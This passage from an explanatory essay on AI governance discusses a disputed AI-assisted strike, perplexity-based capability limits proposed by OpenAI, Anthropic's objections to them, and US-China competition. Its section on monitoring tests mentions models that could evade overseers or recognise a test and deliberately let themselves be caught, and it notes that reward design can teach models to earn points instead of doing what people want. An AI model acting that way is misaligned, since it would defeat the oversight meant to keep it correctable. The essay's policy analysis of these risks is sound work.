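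The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported Amodei as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

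People may have had time to decide despite the pace, because many officers can review different targets at once. At half an hour per target, 1,000 reviews take 500 hours, which about 21 officers working around the clock could complete in a day. But more time wouldn't have helped if the file was out of date and the reviewer had nothing else to consult. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't tell whether anyone reviewed the Minab target properly, or whether a proper review would have revealed the school.

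The incentive to skip review is clear enough, though. If an enemy moves its missile launchers every 20 minutes, an army that spends half an hour reviewing each target will keep hitting empty ground. An army that skips the review will hit more launchers, and probably more schools. Each side can expect the other to reason the same way, and no court could impose a charge of 5 on either.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

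Another response is to keep AI from getting so far ahead that people can't supervise it. OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier AI improves each year. That would delay a large capability gap but not prevent it, since anything that grows by 10% a year doubles in about seven years.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30, 2026. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control. The limits would rise as safety measures improved and as people became more capable. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each limit, and the main requirement at the first would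 be that people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to get it.

For a yardstick they favour perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the same month in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

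log-perplexity = the average of −log(p) over the whole text.

Better predictions give a lower score. On a collection of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. With natural logarithms, those scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a score they won't go below until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI. He named no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

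Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on this one because it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards it for successful results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index.

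| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also thinks developers could manipulate the score. He thinks a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to earn points instead of doing what people want. He also objects that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

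Pachocki had already conceded that the score doesn't capture gains from reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Companies can compare scores with some cooperation, though. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft ran one of its models on OpenAI's test text and got a score of 0.819.

Kaplan would combine capability tests of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors based inside the companies. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. His proposed legislation would also let a regulator ban the release of models that are too dangerous, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown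 in AI Development* (2026).

The tests of evasion are the item on Kaplan's list most relevant to human control. Log-perplexity measures only the model, so somebody would still have to guess which score corresponds to a manageable gap between the model and its overseers. Developers could instead agree to stop whenever overseers, with all their tools, caught fewer than 90% of a model's planted attempts to evade them. This rule would automatically allow more capable models as oversight improved. However, a model might recognise the test and let itself be caught.

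Any limit also has to survive competition from abroad. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Without an agreed figure, "get ahead first" can be used to put off a slowdown indefinitely.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that slowing down would set the United States back less than people fear. It puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. An American slowdown would therefore slow them too. Restricting computing power or automated research would probably shrink the lead without eliminating it. Holding back public releases might even widen the lead, since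 Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. But a company could keep building more capable models privately, so delayed releases do little to limit the capability gap.

### What each measure would protect

A limit on capability protects people's ability to catch an AI's mistakes, which the checking version of the argument depends on. But it works by preventing a superior AI from existing, so it doesn't show that people could control one. It also gives up everything the more capable AI would have done. If that AI would have found a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, a two-year delay would mean 200,000 more deaths. Mowshowitz thinks having no limit would be worse. In *AI #197* he argues that strong forces would push people to hand the future to a superintelligence even if it were aligned, and that it makes little sense to keep building one without a good plan for avoiding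 that.

Liability preserves employers' reason to pay for checks, and it costs them little while the checks are useful. In the original two-firm example, it costs the firms nothing and raises each one's profit by 3. But once AI checkers are better and cheaper than people, liability gives firms a reason to use them instead. To keep people employed as checkers, the law would have to charge firms for not using them, even where this did no harm. With the improved AI, that would cost each firm 2 a year.

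The only way to guarantee people a part in the work, however capable AI becomes, is to require that a human do some of it. This slows the work, which has to wait for people, and may leave some computing power unused, as in Ide and Talamàs's economy with non-autonomous AI. Competition adds to these drawbacks, because a country that requires a human signature on every shipping contract could lose the business to one that doesn't. The firms that stay will have little reason to pay people to do more than sign.

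All three measures need someone who can enforce them against companies that would profit from breaking them, and possibly against the AI itself. A limit on capability is easier to enforce because it keeps AI systems within what inspectors can understand. Liability and signature rules let AI keep improving, so investigators would have to prove what went wrong inside systems they understood less every year.
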